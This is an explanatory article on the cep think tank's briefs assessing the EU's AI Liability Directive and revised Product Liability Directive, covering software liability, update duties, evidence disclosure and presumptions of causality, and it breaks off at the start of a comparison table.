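# Centrum für Europäische Politik (cep) on the EU's AI Liability Directive and Product Liability Directive

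## cep and the two liability proposals of September 2022

The Centrum für Europäische Politik (cep) is a think tank in Freiburg, Germany, that assesses European Union legislation, usually before the EU adopts it. On 28 September 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed two directives on who pays when modern technology does harm. A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its national law. One proposal was a new version of the Product Liability Directive of 1985, under which the makers of defective products compensate the people those products injure. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove a claim in court when an artificial intelligence (AI) system had played a part in the damage. cep published a brief on each proposal. It approved of much of the product liability text, with reservations about procedure, and doubted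 that the EU had the power to pass the AI Liability Directive.

cep is the think tank of a non-profit foundation, the Stiftung Ordnungspolitik, and is a different body from the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels. Besides Freiburg, cep works from Berlin, Paris and Rome. Its money comes mostly from donations: about 1.47 million of the foundation's 1.66 million euros of income in 2025, according to the Stiftung Ordnungspolitik's *Rechenschaftsbericht 2025*, its annual report. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the foundation's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, shows no public grants above 10,000 euros. It also names no individual donors, so outsiders have to take cep's independence from vested interests largely on trust.

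The foundation's report openly places its economics in the Freiburg School of Walter Eucken and Friedrich August von Hayek. In this view, the state sets the rules, people act freely within them, and the state intervenes directly only when a market has failed to reach an efficient result. The lawyers ask whether the EU treaties give the EU the power to act, whether the member states could do the job themselves (subsidiarity), and whether a measure goes further than it must (proportionality). The foundation also holds that EU lawmakers often check subsidiarity by rote and often breach it. The liability briefs are partly predictable from these positions. Liability law suits the Freiburg School about as well as any regulation can, since it puts a price on harm and leaves firms to work out how to avoid it. EU rules on how national courts take evidence are harder to justify on these principles.

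The briefs follow a fixed plan, beginning with a summary of the proposal that gives article numbers. The next page covers the state of the legislative process and lists the responsible officials and members of parliament under the heading "Options for Influencing the Political Process". The rest consists of an economic assessment, a legal assessment and a conclusion. cep also grades EU proposals in the colours of a traffic light. *Our traffic lights system* sets out a five-step scale from approval without changes to outright rejection. In a self-description, cep (2022) said its team was half economists and half lawyers and listed influence on political decisions among its tasks. The briefs are therefore written with amendments in view. Neither reports new data, and their arguments rest on the legal texts, case law and other people's studies.

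cep published *Product Liability* (Harta and Mazzone, 2023) in early 2023 as cepPolicyBrief No. 2/2023. Lukas Harta is a lawyer and Marco Mazzone an economist. *AI Liability* (Kullas and Harta, 2024) followed as No. 1/2024 on 23 January 2024, almost sixteen months after the Commission made its proposal. Matthias Kullas is cep's expert on digital policy.

### The problem of proof

Suppose a delivery robot swerves on a pavement and breaks a pedestrian's leg. The developer may have trained it on poor data, or the company that runs it may have sent it into streets it was not designed for. The pedestrian knows only that the robot swerved. Yet under the ordinary rules of most member states, the pedestrian must identify the person responsible, show what that person did wrong and show that this caused the broken leg.

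The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) traces the difficulty to three features of AI systems: complexity, autonomy and opacity (the "black box" effect). Finding the right defendant and the right evidence may cost so much up front that the victim never sues. The Commission also saw a problem for businesses. Judges may stretch the old rules case by case to reach a just result, and a company that cannot predict how they will do so cannot easily insure itself. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2022) raises the same concern about proof, citing a 2018 evaluation of the old directive that found the burden of proof hard to meet in complex cases, including those about medicines, smart products and AI.

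Kullas and Harta accepted this diagnosis. Their evidence was Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which the best-scoring large AI model of the time, Meta's Llama 2, got 54 points out of 100. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the index measures how much developers disclose about their models, and a developer could disclose a great deal without anyone being able to explain why a particular robot swerved. The better argument for the diagnosis is the one about who holds the information.

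### Strict and fault-based liability

The Commission's everyday example of a defective product is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Suppose it cuts a customer's hand in a café. Under strict liability, the customer can claim from the manufacturer by showing that the bottle was defective and that the defect caused the cut, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. Now suppose the bottle was sound, but the café owner had left the crate next to a hot oven. A claim against the owner falls under fault-based liability, so the customer has to show that the owner breached a duty of care and that the breach made the bottle burst.

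The proposed Product Liability Directive kept the strict liability of the 1985 directive, while the proposed AI Liability Directive covered fault-based liability. The AI Liability Directive would have helped people prove claims they already had under national or other EU law, by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence and presume a causal link. It would not have created a new right to compensation.

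The Commission wrote that there was "no overlap" between the two proposals. This is correct about their legal grounds but misleading in practice, because the same accident can give rise to both strict and fault-based claims. The injured pedestrian could sue the robot's maker for the defect and for negligence, and sue the operating company for sending the robot where it should not have gone. Harta and Mazzone point out that German-style "producer liability", the fault-based claim against a manufacturer, exists alongside product liability, and the Product Liability proposal expressly left such claims unaffected. A victim with a good strict liability claim would seldom bother with a fault-based one, which is harder to win. Fault-based claims matter when strict liability is unavailable because the party at fault neither made nor sold the product, the victim is a company, or product liability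 does not cover the type of loss.

The European Parliament had asked in October 2020 for strict liability, but only for certain AI technologies. In the Commission's public consultation, which received 233 responses, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability coupled with compulsory insurance. Most of the businesses that replied thought strict liability disproportionate. The Commission decided to ease the burden of proof first and to review the case for strict liability within five years of the date by which member states had to apply the directive. It reasoned that AI products able to endanger the public at large were not yet widely available.

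### Who could claim, from whom and for what

The table sets out the scope of the two texts as the Commission proposed them.

| | Product Liability proposal | AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Ground of the claim | A defective product caused the damage | Somebody's fault influenced what an AI system did or failed to do, and damage followed |
| Who can claim | Individuals, those who take over their rights (such as heirs or insurers), and representatives | The same, and also companies and public bodies |
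| From whom | The manufacturer; failing a manufacturer in the EU, others in the supply chain | Whoever was at fault, typically the AI system's provider or user |
| For what damage | Financial loss from death, injury (including psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data, but not where the property or data served only professional purposes | Whatever damage national law compensates |
| Room for national law | None unless the directive grants it (full harmonisation) | Member states may favour claimants further (minimum harmonisation) |

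In its product liability proposal, the Commission wanted an injured person always to have someone in the EU to sue. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable. If there is neither, liability falls on the fulfilment service provider, a firm that does at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the goods. If there is none of these, a distributor is liable unless it names its own supplier within a month. The same rule applies to an online marketplace if an average consumer would have taken the marketplace itself for the seller. Harta and Mazzone considered only the representatives, fulfilment firms and platforms really new to the list. They welcomed all three and expected hardly any extra burden for platforms, which other EU laws already oblige to know their traders.

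They also welcomed the end of the old directive's €500 threshold, which excluded small claims and reduced larger ones, so a person with €550 of damage could recover only €50. The Commission also proposed abolishing the ceilings on total liability, which in Germany stood at €85 million for personal injury. They approved of compensation for lost data in principle but asked how the loss should be valued. If a faulty USB stick destroyed a private photo collection, the maker would owe compensation, but the proposal gave no method for calculating the amount.

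Harta and Mazzone's case for covering psychological harm is less convincing. They cite an estimate that mental illness costs EU countries more than four percent of their gross domestic product. But the figure covers mental illness from every cause, and they do not estimate how much of it comes from defective products, the only part a liability rule could address.

The AI Liability Directive would have covered more kinds of damage than the Product Liability Directive, since it applied to any loss for which national law grants compensation. In some member states that includes discrimination, so a job applicant unlawfully screened out by a recruitment system might have relied on it without having suffered physical injury or property damage. It was narrower in that it excluded contractual claims and cases in which an AI system only informed or advised a human who then made the decision. The Commission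 reasoned that in those advisory cases the damage can be traced to a human act, so proof is no harder than usual.

Kullas and Harta saw merit in the exclusion for advice. It leaves people responsible for their own decisions and makes room for AI systems that are still imperfect and improve with users' feedback. But they also saw that the exclusion might not work in practice, because research suggests that people sometimes trust machine recommendations too much, which leaves only a nominal difference between advising and deciding. They drew a parallel with a judgment of 7 December 2023 on SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under data protection law if the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants a loan. On this reasoning, an AI company could not escape the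 directive by telling its customers to treat the output as mere information, since what the customers did in practice would count.

The parallel is a good one, though no court would have had to follow it, because the SCHUFA judgment interprets a different law with a different purpose. A more basic objection to the exclusion, which does not depend on how much people trust machines, is that tracing damage to a human act does not establish that the human was at fault. If a bank clerk reasonably relied on a faulty score, the fault lies with the people who built or ran the scoring system, and the victim still faces an opaque system, but without the directive's help.

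### Terms on loan from the draft AI Act

The Commission took the AI Liability Directive's definitions from the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI, which it had proposed in 2021 and which Parliament and the member states were still negotiating. The "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, in order to market it or put it into service under their own name or trademark. An importer or distributor that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. The "user" is a business or public authority that uses the system in its work. When a hospital runs an AI system on its patients, for example, the user is the hospital rather than the patients.

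A "high-risk AI system" belongs to a category on which the AI Act places special obligations. *AI Liability* (Kullas 2024), written for a general audience, explains that a system's classification depends largely on its function and purpose and its possible effects on health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the proposed directive, judges could have ordered disclosure only about high-risk systems. For claims against providers of these systems, the directive listed the breaches of the AI Act that could trigger the presumption of causality, including poor training data, missing human oversight and inadequate accuracy or cybersecurity.

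Kullas and Harta welcomed the AI Liability Directive's use of terms from the AI Act. Shared terms let courts and companies apply the two laws coherently, and a firm that is a provider under one is also a provider under the other. They asked for the same consistency with the EU's rules for medical devices. They also noted a drawback, which was that the directive now depended on an unfinished law. It was drafted on the assumption that the line between high-risk and other systems and the duties of providers would survive the negotiations. Parliament and the member states could therefore not sensibly debate the liability text until the AI Act was final, and Parliament was in fact waiting.

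The warning was sound, because the AI Act that the EU adopted later in 2024 calls the user a "deployer" and defines an AI system without the draft's list of programming techniques. Lawmakers could have fixed such mismatches by editing, so this was a reason to wait rather than to reject the proposal. But waiting left the AI Liability Directive well behind the Product Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed on the same day.

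The EU adopted the product liability reform in 2024, as Directive (EU) 2024/2853. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025.

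## Software as a product and the effect of liability on innovation

The 1985 directive defined a product as a movable thing and added electricity by name, which left the status of software unclear. A program built into a washing machine was part of a movable thing, but a downloaded app has no physical form, and a lawyer could just as well call it a service, which the directive did not cover. The explicit mention of electricity could also imply that the directive covered intangible goods only when it named them. If an app overheated a boiler and started a kitchen fire, the owner's strict liability claim against the app's developer depended on whether the court classified the app as a product.

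The Product Liability proposal listed software as a product, along with digital manufacturing files, which contain the instructions a 3D printer or similar machine needs to make an object. Harta and Mazzone thought this would increase legal certainty, because it would end the argument over whether software was a product or a service and make the answer the same in every member state.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), adopted on the basis of the proposal, treats software as a product whether it is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A digital service other than internet access counts as a component if the manufacturer controls it and the product needs it to perform one of its functions, as with live traffic data for a navigation system.

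Information is still not a product under the directive, so e-books, media files and bare source code stay outside it. If an e-book describes a poisonous mushroom as edible, the reader has no claim under the directive. An app that misidentifies the same mushroom from a photo is software, but the harm still comes from wrong information. The directive has no test for such cases, which are important for AI systems that mainly produce text. Harta and Mazzone's statement that the reform would eliminate the uncertainty is therefore right for software that runs machines but too optimistic for software that informs people.

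The Commission's proposal exempted free and open-source software, which anyone may use, change and pass on. The exemption applied only if the software's makers developed or supplied it outside a commercial activity. Harta and Mazzone listed the exemption without assessing it and omitted this condition, which will decide many cases. The Commission had put the exemption in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, but the European Parliament and Council moved it into an article, which gives it firmer legal force. Developers lose the exemption if they charge for the software or take users' personal data for anything other than improving its security or compatibility. If a robot maker builds a volunteer's free code into its robots and the code fails, the robot maker is liable, not the volunteer.

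### Prices, insurance and useful products

cep's economic argument begins with who bears the loss. Suppose that one in 10,000 smart heaters starts a fire that does €50,000 of damage, so that each heater carries an expected loss of €5. Without liability, the owners and their neighbours bear that loss. With liability the maker bears it, and a sensor that prevents the fires for €3 a heater pays for itself. The maker fits the sensor and the price goes up by about €3. If the sensor cost €8, the maker would leave it out and insure against the fires instead, and the price would go up by €5 plus the insurer's costs.

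Harta and Mazzone expected the proposal both to make products safer and to raise prices, as manufacturers passed on their insurance premiums. They thought prices would rise mainly for products that the old directive did not cover, which in practice means software. They did not weigh this increase against the losses that buyers would no longer bear. In the example, a buyer who pays €5 more for a heater also avoids an expected loss of up to €5, and the neighbours are better protected without paying anything. Only the part of the increase that goes to lawyers and insurers' overheads is a net cost to society.

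Liability can also drive useful products off the market. Harta and Mazzone give the example of vaccines, where the risk of claims may be too great for the manufacturer even though society wants the product. They wrote that the state must then take over at least part of the risk. A vaccine also protects people who never buy it, so its maker is liable for all of the harm but earns only a fraction of the benefit. When a product disappears because it is dangerous, liability has worked as it should. Harta and Mazzone give no method for telling the two cases apart in advance, and expect that no products will leave the EU market because of the reform. The open-source exception follows similar reasoning to the vaccine example, since volunteers who earn nothing from their code would have little reason to publish it if they had to pay for the damage it caused.

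### The evidence on innovation

Harta and Mazzone expected digital innovation to become more expensive but not to decline in general. They called the effect of liability on innovation controversial and cited one source for both sides, a 2016 book chapter by the legal economist Michael Faure. According to their summary of the chapter, empirical evidence suggests that product liability leads companies to spend more on research and development.

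This evidence is weak support for a forecast about software because it is second-hand and the brief does not say which industries or countries it comes from. Research spending is also a poor measure of innovation here, because a company that fears lawsuits may spend more on testing while bringing fewer new products to market.

American studies that directly measured the effect of liability on innovation suggest that it depends on how large the risk is and who carries it. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that liability costs raised manufacturers' research effort at low and moderate levels and reduced it at very high ones. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that US state laws limiting the liability of doctors and hospitals were associated with fewer patents for medical devices. A plausible reason is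 that hospitals facing less liability have less reason to buy safer equipment. But in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), they found that liability risk had a large negative effect. After the risk rose sharply for companies supplying polymers for medical implants, innovation in implants fell, though innovation in polymers did not.

These results support cep's forecast for large software companies whose liability is moderate compared with their sales, but give more cause for concern about small suppliers. A firm that sells a software component for a few thousand euros may face claims for millions if the component goes into a car or a medical device, and it may decide that the sale is not worth the risk. The European Parliament and Council dealt with part of this problem by allowing a manufacturer to agree not to reclaim compensation from a small software company whose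 component it uses. The injured person can still sue the small company directly.

The debate over the German law implementing the directive has produced forecasts but few figures. In its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the Bundesregierung (federal government) estimates that compliance costs for business will not change, but this estimate covers only the effort of following rules, not compensation or insurance premiums. In its opinion of the same title (2026), the Bundesrat, the chamber representing the German states, points to a heavier financial burden on manufacturers, especially those of components. The German insurers' association, GDV, expects more, longer and more complex lawsuits, and significantly higher costs for insured companies and their insurers. Harta and Mazzone had expected no lasting surge in claims, because claimants would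 still have to meet the conditions for liability and safer products would cause fewer accidents.

The insurers know the market better than cep does, but they have an interest in narrow liability and do not quantify their forecast. The Federation of German Industries has a similar interest. In its entry in the Lobbyregister des Bundestages (2026), it calls for a restrictive reading of the new rules to protect innovation. German lawmakers could do little to meet this demand, because the directive fully harmonises the rules and bars them from giving injured people less protection than it grants.

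### AI systems that only advise

The AI Liability Directive's exclusion of systems that only inform a human decision is in tension with this view of liability. Kullas and Harta saw it as an advantage that the exclusion would help bring imperfect AI into use. But by the earlier brief's reasoning, liability does the most good when products are imperfect, because their makers have the most left to fix. The exclusion would have left the risk mainly with the doctor or loan officer using the system, who can be more careful in following its advice but cannot retrain it.

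The parallel that Kullas and Harta drew with the SCHUFA judgment makes the exclusion look odder still. Lenders rely on SCHUFA's credit scores because the scores are good, and the EU court treated the scores as decisions because lenders relied on them. Kullas and Harta warned that AI providers could likewise come under the directive because their systems worked well. A diagnostic system good enough that doctors nearly always followed it would have been covered, but a worse one that they often overruled would not. A provider could even have become subject to the directive without changing its software, merely because its customers had come to trust the software. Courts would have had to establish case by case how people actually used each system.

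The 2024 Product Liability Directive contains no such exclusion. If diagnostic software misses a tumour and the doctor relies on it, the patient can claim compensation from the software's maker, provided that the software was less safe than the public may expect. A mistake by the doctor does not reduce what the maker owes the patient. However, the directive does not help people scored by companies like SCHUFA, because purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give rise to a claim. An applicant who is refused a loan has to rely on other laws.

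### Liability for missing updates

The factory gate principle makes manufacturers liable only for defects that were present when the product was placed on the market. This suits a glass bottle, which the manufacturer no longer controls after the sale, but a smart heater may stay connected to its manufacturer's servers for years. Suppose a heater was safe when it was sold in 2027, but in 2031 attackers find a way to override its temperature limit and start a fire. Under the factory gate principle, the manufacturer could argue that the defect arose after the sale. The proposed Product Liability Directive removed this defence for defects caused by software, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, if the software or update was under the manufacturer's control.

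Harta and Mazzone approved, because software always contains errors, new security holes keep appearing, and only the manufacturer can close them. A manufacturer would be liable for a cyberattack if the public could reasonably expect the product to withstand it, but not for an attack that even the best precautions could not have stopped. They conceded that this standard was vague and thought it would probably have to stay vague because products differ so much.

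They also welcomed the rule that manufacturers are not liable for harm caused by a customer's failure to install an update. The European Parliament and Council kept the rule and added that courts may reduce or refuse compensation to injured people who negligently ignored an update. The rule gives owners a reason to install updates, but it can disadvantage bystanders. If the heater's owner ignored the update and the fire spread to the flat next door, the neighbour may have to claim from the owner, who is liable only if at fault.

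Harta and Mazzone objected mainly to how long manufacturers would have to supply updates. The proposal set no period for this, but claims expired ten years after the product had been placed on the market, so a manufacturer that wanted to be safe from liability had to supply updates for ten years. The draft Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of digital products, required updates for at most five years after a product was placed on the market. The draft ecodesign rules for phones and tablets required them for at least five years from the end of sales. For a phone that reached the market in January 2027, of a model sold until the end of 2028, the Cyber Resilience Act would require updates until January 2032 at the latest and the ecodesign rules until at least the end of 2033, while liability would last until January 2037.

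No major manufacturer at the time provided updates for close to ten years. According to Harta and Mazzone, Android phones received security updates for three to four years on average and five at most, while iPhones received regular updates for four to six years. They liked the incentive to keep phones in use for longer, because doing so saves raw materials such as rare earths. But they warned that too long a period could hold back innovation by tying new software to outdated hardware, and they asked lawmakers to set the same period in all three laws.

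The European Parliament and Council kept the ten-year liability period and stated that the Product Liability Directive imposes no duty to supply updates. The final 2024 Cyber Resilience Act turned the draft's five-year maximum for security support into a minimum for most products, which narrows but does not close the gap between the support and liability periods. Manufacturers also cannot end their liability by ending support, because the directive treats a product as under their control for as long as they are able to supply updates, whether or not they do.

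cep's objection is sound as far as planning goes, since a company cannot tell from the directive when it may safely stop. But the ten years are only the point at which claims expire. Before then, the claimant still has to show that the product was less safe than the public may expect, and the directive lists a product's expected lifespan among the things that matter here. A court could well decide that nobody may expect security updates for a nine-year-old phone. A single five-year period for updates and liability would have had a cost that the brief does not mention, since someone injured in the seventh year could have had no claim even if the manufacturer had known of the flaw and could have fixed it cheaply.

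For injuries that are slow to appear, such as the side effects of some medicines, the Commission had proposed a time limit of 15 years for compensation claims instead of ten, and cep agreed. The final directive sets the limit for these injuries at 25 years.

### Small claims and very large ones

The old €500 threshold was meant to keep trivial cases out of court. Harta and Mazzone accepted that abolishing it might bring more lawsuits. They saw an advantage in collective actions, which bundle many small claims into one case and so give manufacturers a reason to prevent damage that no single customer would sue over.

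The European Parliament and Council abolished the threshold, but they still cited the risk of excessive litigation when they narrowed compensation for lost data. The Commission had wanted to exclude data only if the owner used it exclusively for professional purposes, whereas the final directive excludes data with any professional use. If a faulty drive destroys a freelancer's family photos and client files, the freelancer can therefore claim for the photos but not for the client files.

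The directive also partly resolves Harta and Mazzone's question about how to value lost data. Compensation includes the cost of recovering or restoring the data, and an owner who can restore everything from a backup at no cost has suffered no material loss. National law governs the rest of the calculation. The amount owed for photos that nobody can restore remains as uncertain as it was when cep raised the point.

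The directive also forbids ceilings on liability, so Germany has to give up its limit for personal injury. cep supported this because it treats victims alike across the EU and gives manufacturers more reason to prevent damage. The brief does not discuss how removing the ceiling affects insurance for software makers. A fault in a production line usually affects one batch, whereas a faulty update can reach every device within hours. Losses that hit all customers at once are hard to insure because the insurer cannot offset a bad case against many good ones. If premiums for software makers rise steeply, the end of the ceiling is a more likely cause than the return of claims below €500.

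### Application from December 2026

The directive was signed on 23 October 2024 and entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* states that the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

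The German government sent its bill to implement the Product Liability Directive to parliament on 25 February 2026. The bill followed the directive closely, including on the open-source exception, liability for missing updates and the expiry periods of ten and 25 years. The Bundestag passed the law in October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported on 1 December that it applies from 9 December. It replaces the German Product Liability Act of 1989.

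The 1985 directive continues to govern older products. If a delivery robot enters the market in November 2026 and injures someone in 2030, the victim's claim falls under the old rules, which leave the status of software unsettled. Such claims can arise until late 2036. However, a software update that changes a product's purpose and adds a new hazard can count as a substantial modification. The European Parliament and Council treat a product modified in this way as newly placed on the market at the time of the update.

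## Disclosure of evidence and presumptions of causality

Both 2022 proposals used the same two tools to make it easier for claimants to prove their case. Under a disclosure duty, a court can order a party to hand over relevant evidence it holds. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court must treat a fact as true unless the defendant disproves it.

### An invented case under the AI Liability Directive

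This example adds some invented details to the case of the delivery robot that broke a pedestrian's leg, and treats the AI Liability Directive as if it had become law. The robot's camera system, which detects people in its path, is a high-risk AI system. Its developer trained it almost entirely on daytime footage, and the accident happened at dusk. The pedestrian knows nothing about the footage.

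She first asks the developer and the delivery company for their records, and both refuse. The European Commission specified that a refusal before any court order should not lead a court to presume fault. But the refusals allow her to seek a court order, since a person who has not yet sued can do so only after a company has turned down a request.

She then has to show the court facts and evidence that make a claim plausible, perhaps a hospital report and a witness statement. The court may order both companies to disclose what is necessary and proportionate, such as the relevant part of a data set instead of all of it, and it can restrict who sees trade secrets. Suppose the delivery company complies and its logs show that it used the robot as the instructions allowed. The pedestrian then sues the developer instead, which has disclosed nothing.

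During the lawsuit, the court orders the developer to disclose its training records, and the developer again fails to comply. The court must now presume the breach of the duty of care that the records would have helped to prove, in this case a breach of the AI Act's duty to use training data of adequate quality. The developer can rebut this presumption with its own evidence. As the article is worded, the presumption applies only to a defendant who defies an order made in a lawsuit, so the developer's earlier silence did not trigger it.

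Proving the breach is not enough to win the case, because the poor training data may not have caused this accident. Explaining how the data led the system to miss a person at dusk could require an analysis that even the developer cannot carry out. The court therefore presumes that the breach caused the system's output, or its failure to produce one, such as a command to brake. It does so only if the duty was directly intended to prevent this kind of damage and the breach is reasonably likely to have influenced the output. Training data without dusk scenes would probably meet both conditions, but a failure to register the system with an authority would not.

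The pedestrian must still prove that the output, or the lack of one, caused her injury. If the developer argues that its system gave the command to brake but the brakes were worn out, the presumption does not help her, and she needs the robot's logs to answer that argument.

The developer can escape the presumption by showing that its breach could not have caused the damage, for example with tests in which the system recognised people equally well at dusk. The presumption also does not apply if the developer shows that the pedestrian has reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. The Commission thought this exception could encourage companies to document their systems and comply with disclosure orders.

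If the camera system had not been high-risk, the directive would have given the pedestrian no right to request disclosure. The court would have presumed the causal link only if it found the link excessively difficult for her to prove.

### The same case under the Product Liability proposal

The pedestrian can also bring a strict liability claim against the robot's manufacturer, and against the developer as the maker of a defective component. She needs to prove that a defect caused her injury, but not that anyone breached a duty. The proposal gives her no access to evidence before she sues. It also gives her no access to the delivery company's records, because the company is not a defendant.

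Under the European Commission's text, the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered. It also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. A robot that drives into someone on an empty pavement may well count as an obvious malfunction. Manufacturers do not benefit from failing to keep records, since a product that lacks a legally required logging function counts as breaking a safety rule.

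Once the defect is clear, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. Collisions are typical of a robot that fails to detect people, so the pedestrian may need to prove little more than the accident and her injury.

Suppose instead that the robot swerved in a crowd, and nobody can tell whether a safer robot would have done the same. Even full disclosure may not settle this. If technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court presumes what she cannot prove. She must still show that the robot contributed to the damage and that what the court would presume is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions and can also dispute that proof is excessively difficult.

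### cep's reasons for supporting easier proof

Kullas and Harta approved of disclosure because it helps victims find out whether the provider, the retailer or the user of an AI system is responsible. It also lets them judge their chances before they pay for a lawsuit. For example, if a pedestrian collided with a delivery robot and the logs showed that the robot was standing still, she could drop her claim early. People with good claims become more likely to sue, which gives companies more reason to obey the AI Act.

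These effects depend on whether the victim can understand the evidence. Most people would need an expert to tell them whether training records support or undermine their case, and the directive didn't help with the cost. Disclosure before a lawsuit would probably have been most useful to insurers that had taken over a victim's claim and to organisations suing on behalf of many victims.

Kullas and Harta thought the presumption of causality appropriate because AI systems are complex and opaque. In their view, its conditions put the parties on a more equal footing while keeping out frivolous claims. Harta and Mazzone had made a similar argument about products in general, saying that nobody can expect the average injured person to understand in detail how a complex product works.

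cep's evidence of opacity, the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index with its top score of 54 out of 100, is now out of date. In the latest edition, from December 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score of 14, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41. Meta, whose Llama 2 had led in 2023, dropped from 60 to 31 in the latest year, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported. Part of the fall reflects stricter criteria.

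The newer scores support the case for disclosure better than the case for the presumption. IBM gives outside researchers enough detail to replicate its training data, while xAI and Midjourney reveal nothing about theirs. Much of the opacity the index measures is therefore the companies' choice, and a court order can overcome it. The presumption is meant for outputs that remain unexplained even after full disclosure.

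Harta and Mazzone were more worried about trade secrets. They wanted courts to order disclosure only where selected evidence was essential to the case, and they pointed out that a manufacturer might rather pay damages than reveal a secret. That could be cheap if a robot has broken one pedestrian's leg. The manufacturer withholds the evidence, the court presumes a defect and the pedestrian receives damages, but the next victim learns nothing from the case. Secrecy becomes expensive if thousands of robots share the flaw, because the manufacturer may have to pay every time.

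### Equality of arms

In both briefs, cep objects that only claimants could ask a court to order disclosure. Equality of arms, the principle that both sides in a lawsuit must have comparable procedural rights, is part of the right to a fair trial under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In the invented case, the developer might want the pedestrian's phone records to show that she was typing a message and stepped into the robot's path, but neither proposal gave it a right to request them.

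cep was right about this gap but went too far in concluding that the AI Liability Directive violated the principle. Whether a trial is fair depends on all the rules that apply to it, and the directive left most national procedure in place. Nothing in it prevented a national court from ordering a claimant to produce evidence. The objection is stronger against the Product Liability proposal, which barred member states from departing from its rules. A national law that let manufacturers demand evidence from victims might have counted as a forbidden departure. cep made the same objection to both texts without drawing this distinction.

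Kullas and Harta also criticised the "very heavy burden of proof" on a defendant who wanted to avoid the presumption of causality by showing that the claimant had access to enough evidence and expertise. They argued that claimants know best what they have access to. The developer does not know, for example, whether the pedestrian's brother is a robotics engineer or whether her insurance pays for experts.

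That is true, but placing the burden on the pedestrian would be no better. She would have to prove a negative, namely that she could not reasonably have obtained the evidence anywhere. The developer could at least point to what it had disclosed and to the documentation and logs that the AI Act requires, which the Commission gave as an example of accessible evidence. Developers that had disclosed little would therefore have faced the heaviest burden.

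The Commission's other proposal had a better solution. Under it, claimants must argue, but need not prove, that proof is excessively difficult, and defendants can contest the point. Combined with a right for defendants to request evidence, this would have met most of cep's concern.

### "Plausible", "likely" and "excessively difficult"

Harta and Mazzone were wrong to write that the Product Liability proposal gave no indication of when complexity makes proof excessively difficult. One of the proposal's recitals lists four factors for courts to consider: the complexity of the product, of the technology, of the data that the claimant would have to analyse and of the causal link. The recital's examples include machine learning and a link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system.

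Kullas and Harta likewise asked that the AI Liability Directive specify what "excessively difficult" meant. A recital already named autonomy and opacity as possible reasons for such difficulty, and added that claimants need not explain how these features make the causal link harder to prove.

The recitals list what courts should consider but do not specify how much difficulty is excessive. This may matter little for AI, since almost any claim about a machine-learning system involves complex technology, and courts would probably accept the difficulty in most cases. A claim under the Product Liability proposal would then often depend on whether a defect was likely. Harta and Mazzone's criticism holds here, because the Commission asked for "sufficiently relevant evidence" without saying how probable the defect had to be. One court might have required a probability above 50 percent and another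 accepted a lower one.

Kullas and Harta also asked how "likely" differed from "plausible", a word that neither proposal explained. The lack of a definition for "plausible" matters more to a claimant at the start of a case, because plausibility determines whether she gets to see the evidence. If judges set the bar too high, the pedestrian would need the training records to show that she is entitled to see them. A bar set too low would let anyone search a company's files for grounds to sue. Courts would have had some guidance, though, since Germany's Federal Court of Justice, as Kullas and Harta noted, had already interpreted a similar condition in competition law as a certain probability based on concrete evidence.

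The Commission was clearer about "reasonably likely", the test for whether a breach had influenced an AI system's output. For example, the test is met if a company lets a robot leave its permitted area and the accident happens outside that area. Kullas and Harta wanted similar examples for the other terms. They called it completely unclear when a claimant could "reasonably" access evidence and expertise. That is slightly too harsh, given the reference to the AI Act's documentation, but the Commission left open how much a claimant would have to spend on an expert.

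### Disclosure for all AI systems

In their economic assessment, Kullas and Harta suggested considering a disclosure duty for all AI systems, because evidence about systems that are not high-risk is just as hard to obtain. In their legal assessment, however, they warned that a broader duty would invite misuse, for instance by companies seeking information about a competitor's product. They thought this danger was greater because "plausible" was undefined and because requesting disclosure carries less financial risk than a lawsuit. A footnote in the economic assessment refers to the legal criticism, but the conclusion does not resolve the conflict.

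The warning is partly justified because companies could claim under the AI Liability Directive. A robot maker could allege that a rival's robot had damaged one of its own and ask for the rival's training records. It would still need a plausible claim, and the court could restrict its access to trade secrets. Companies would have had less opportunity to do this under the Product Liability proposal, which compensated only individuals.

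The Commission limited disclosure to high-risk systems for a different reason. The AI Act requires detailed records only for these systems, and the Commission did not want to push makers of less risky ones into keeping similar records. That is a reason against making companies create records, but a much weaker reason against making them hand over records they already have. cep could reconcile its two views by supporting disclosure for all AI systems only after the claimant has sued, when a baseless claim costs money.

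### The rules of proof in the 2024 directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) changed several of the rules cep had criticised. The table compares the directive with the two proposals.

| | AI Liability Directive | Product Liability proposal | 2024 Product Liability Directive |
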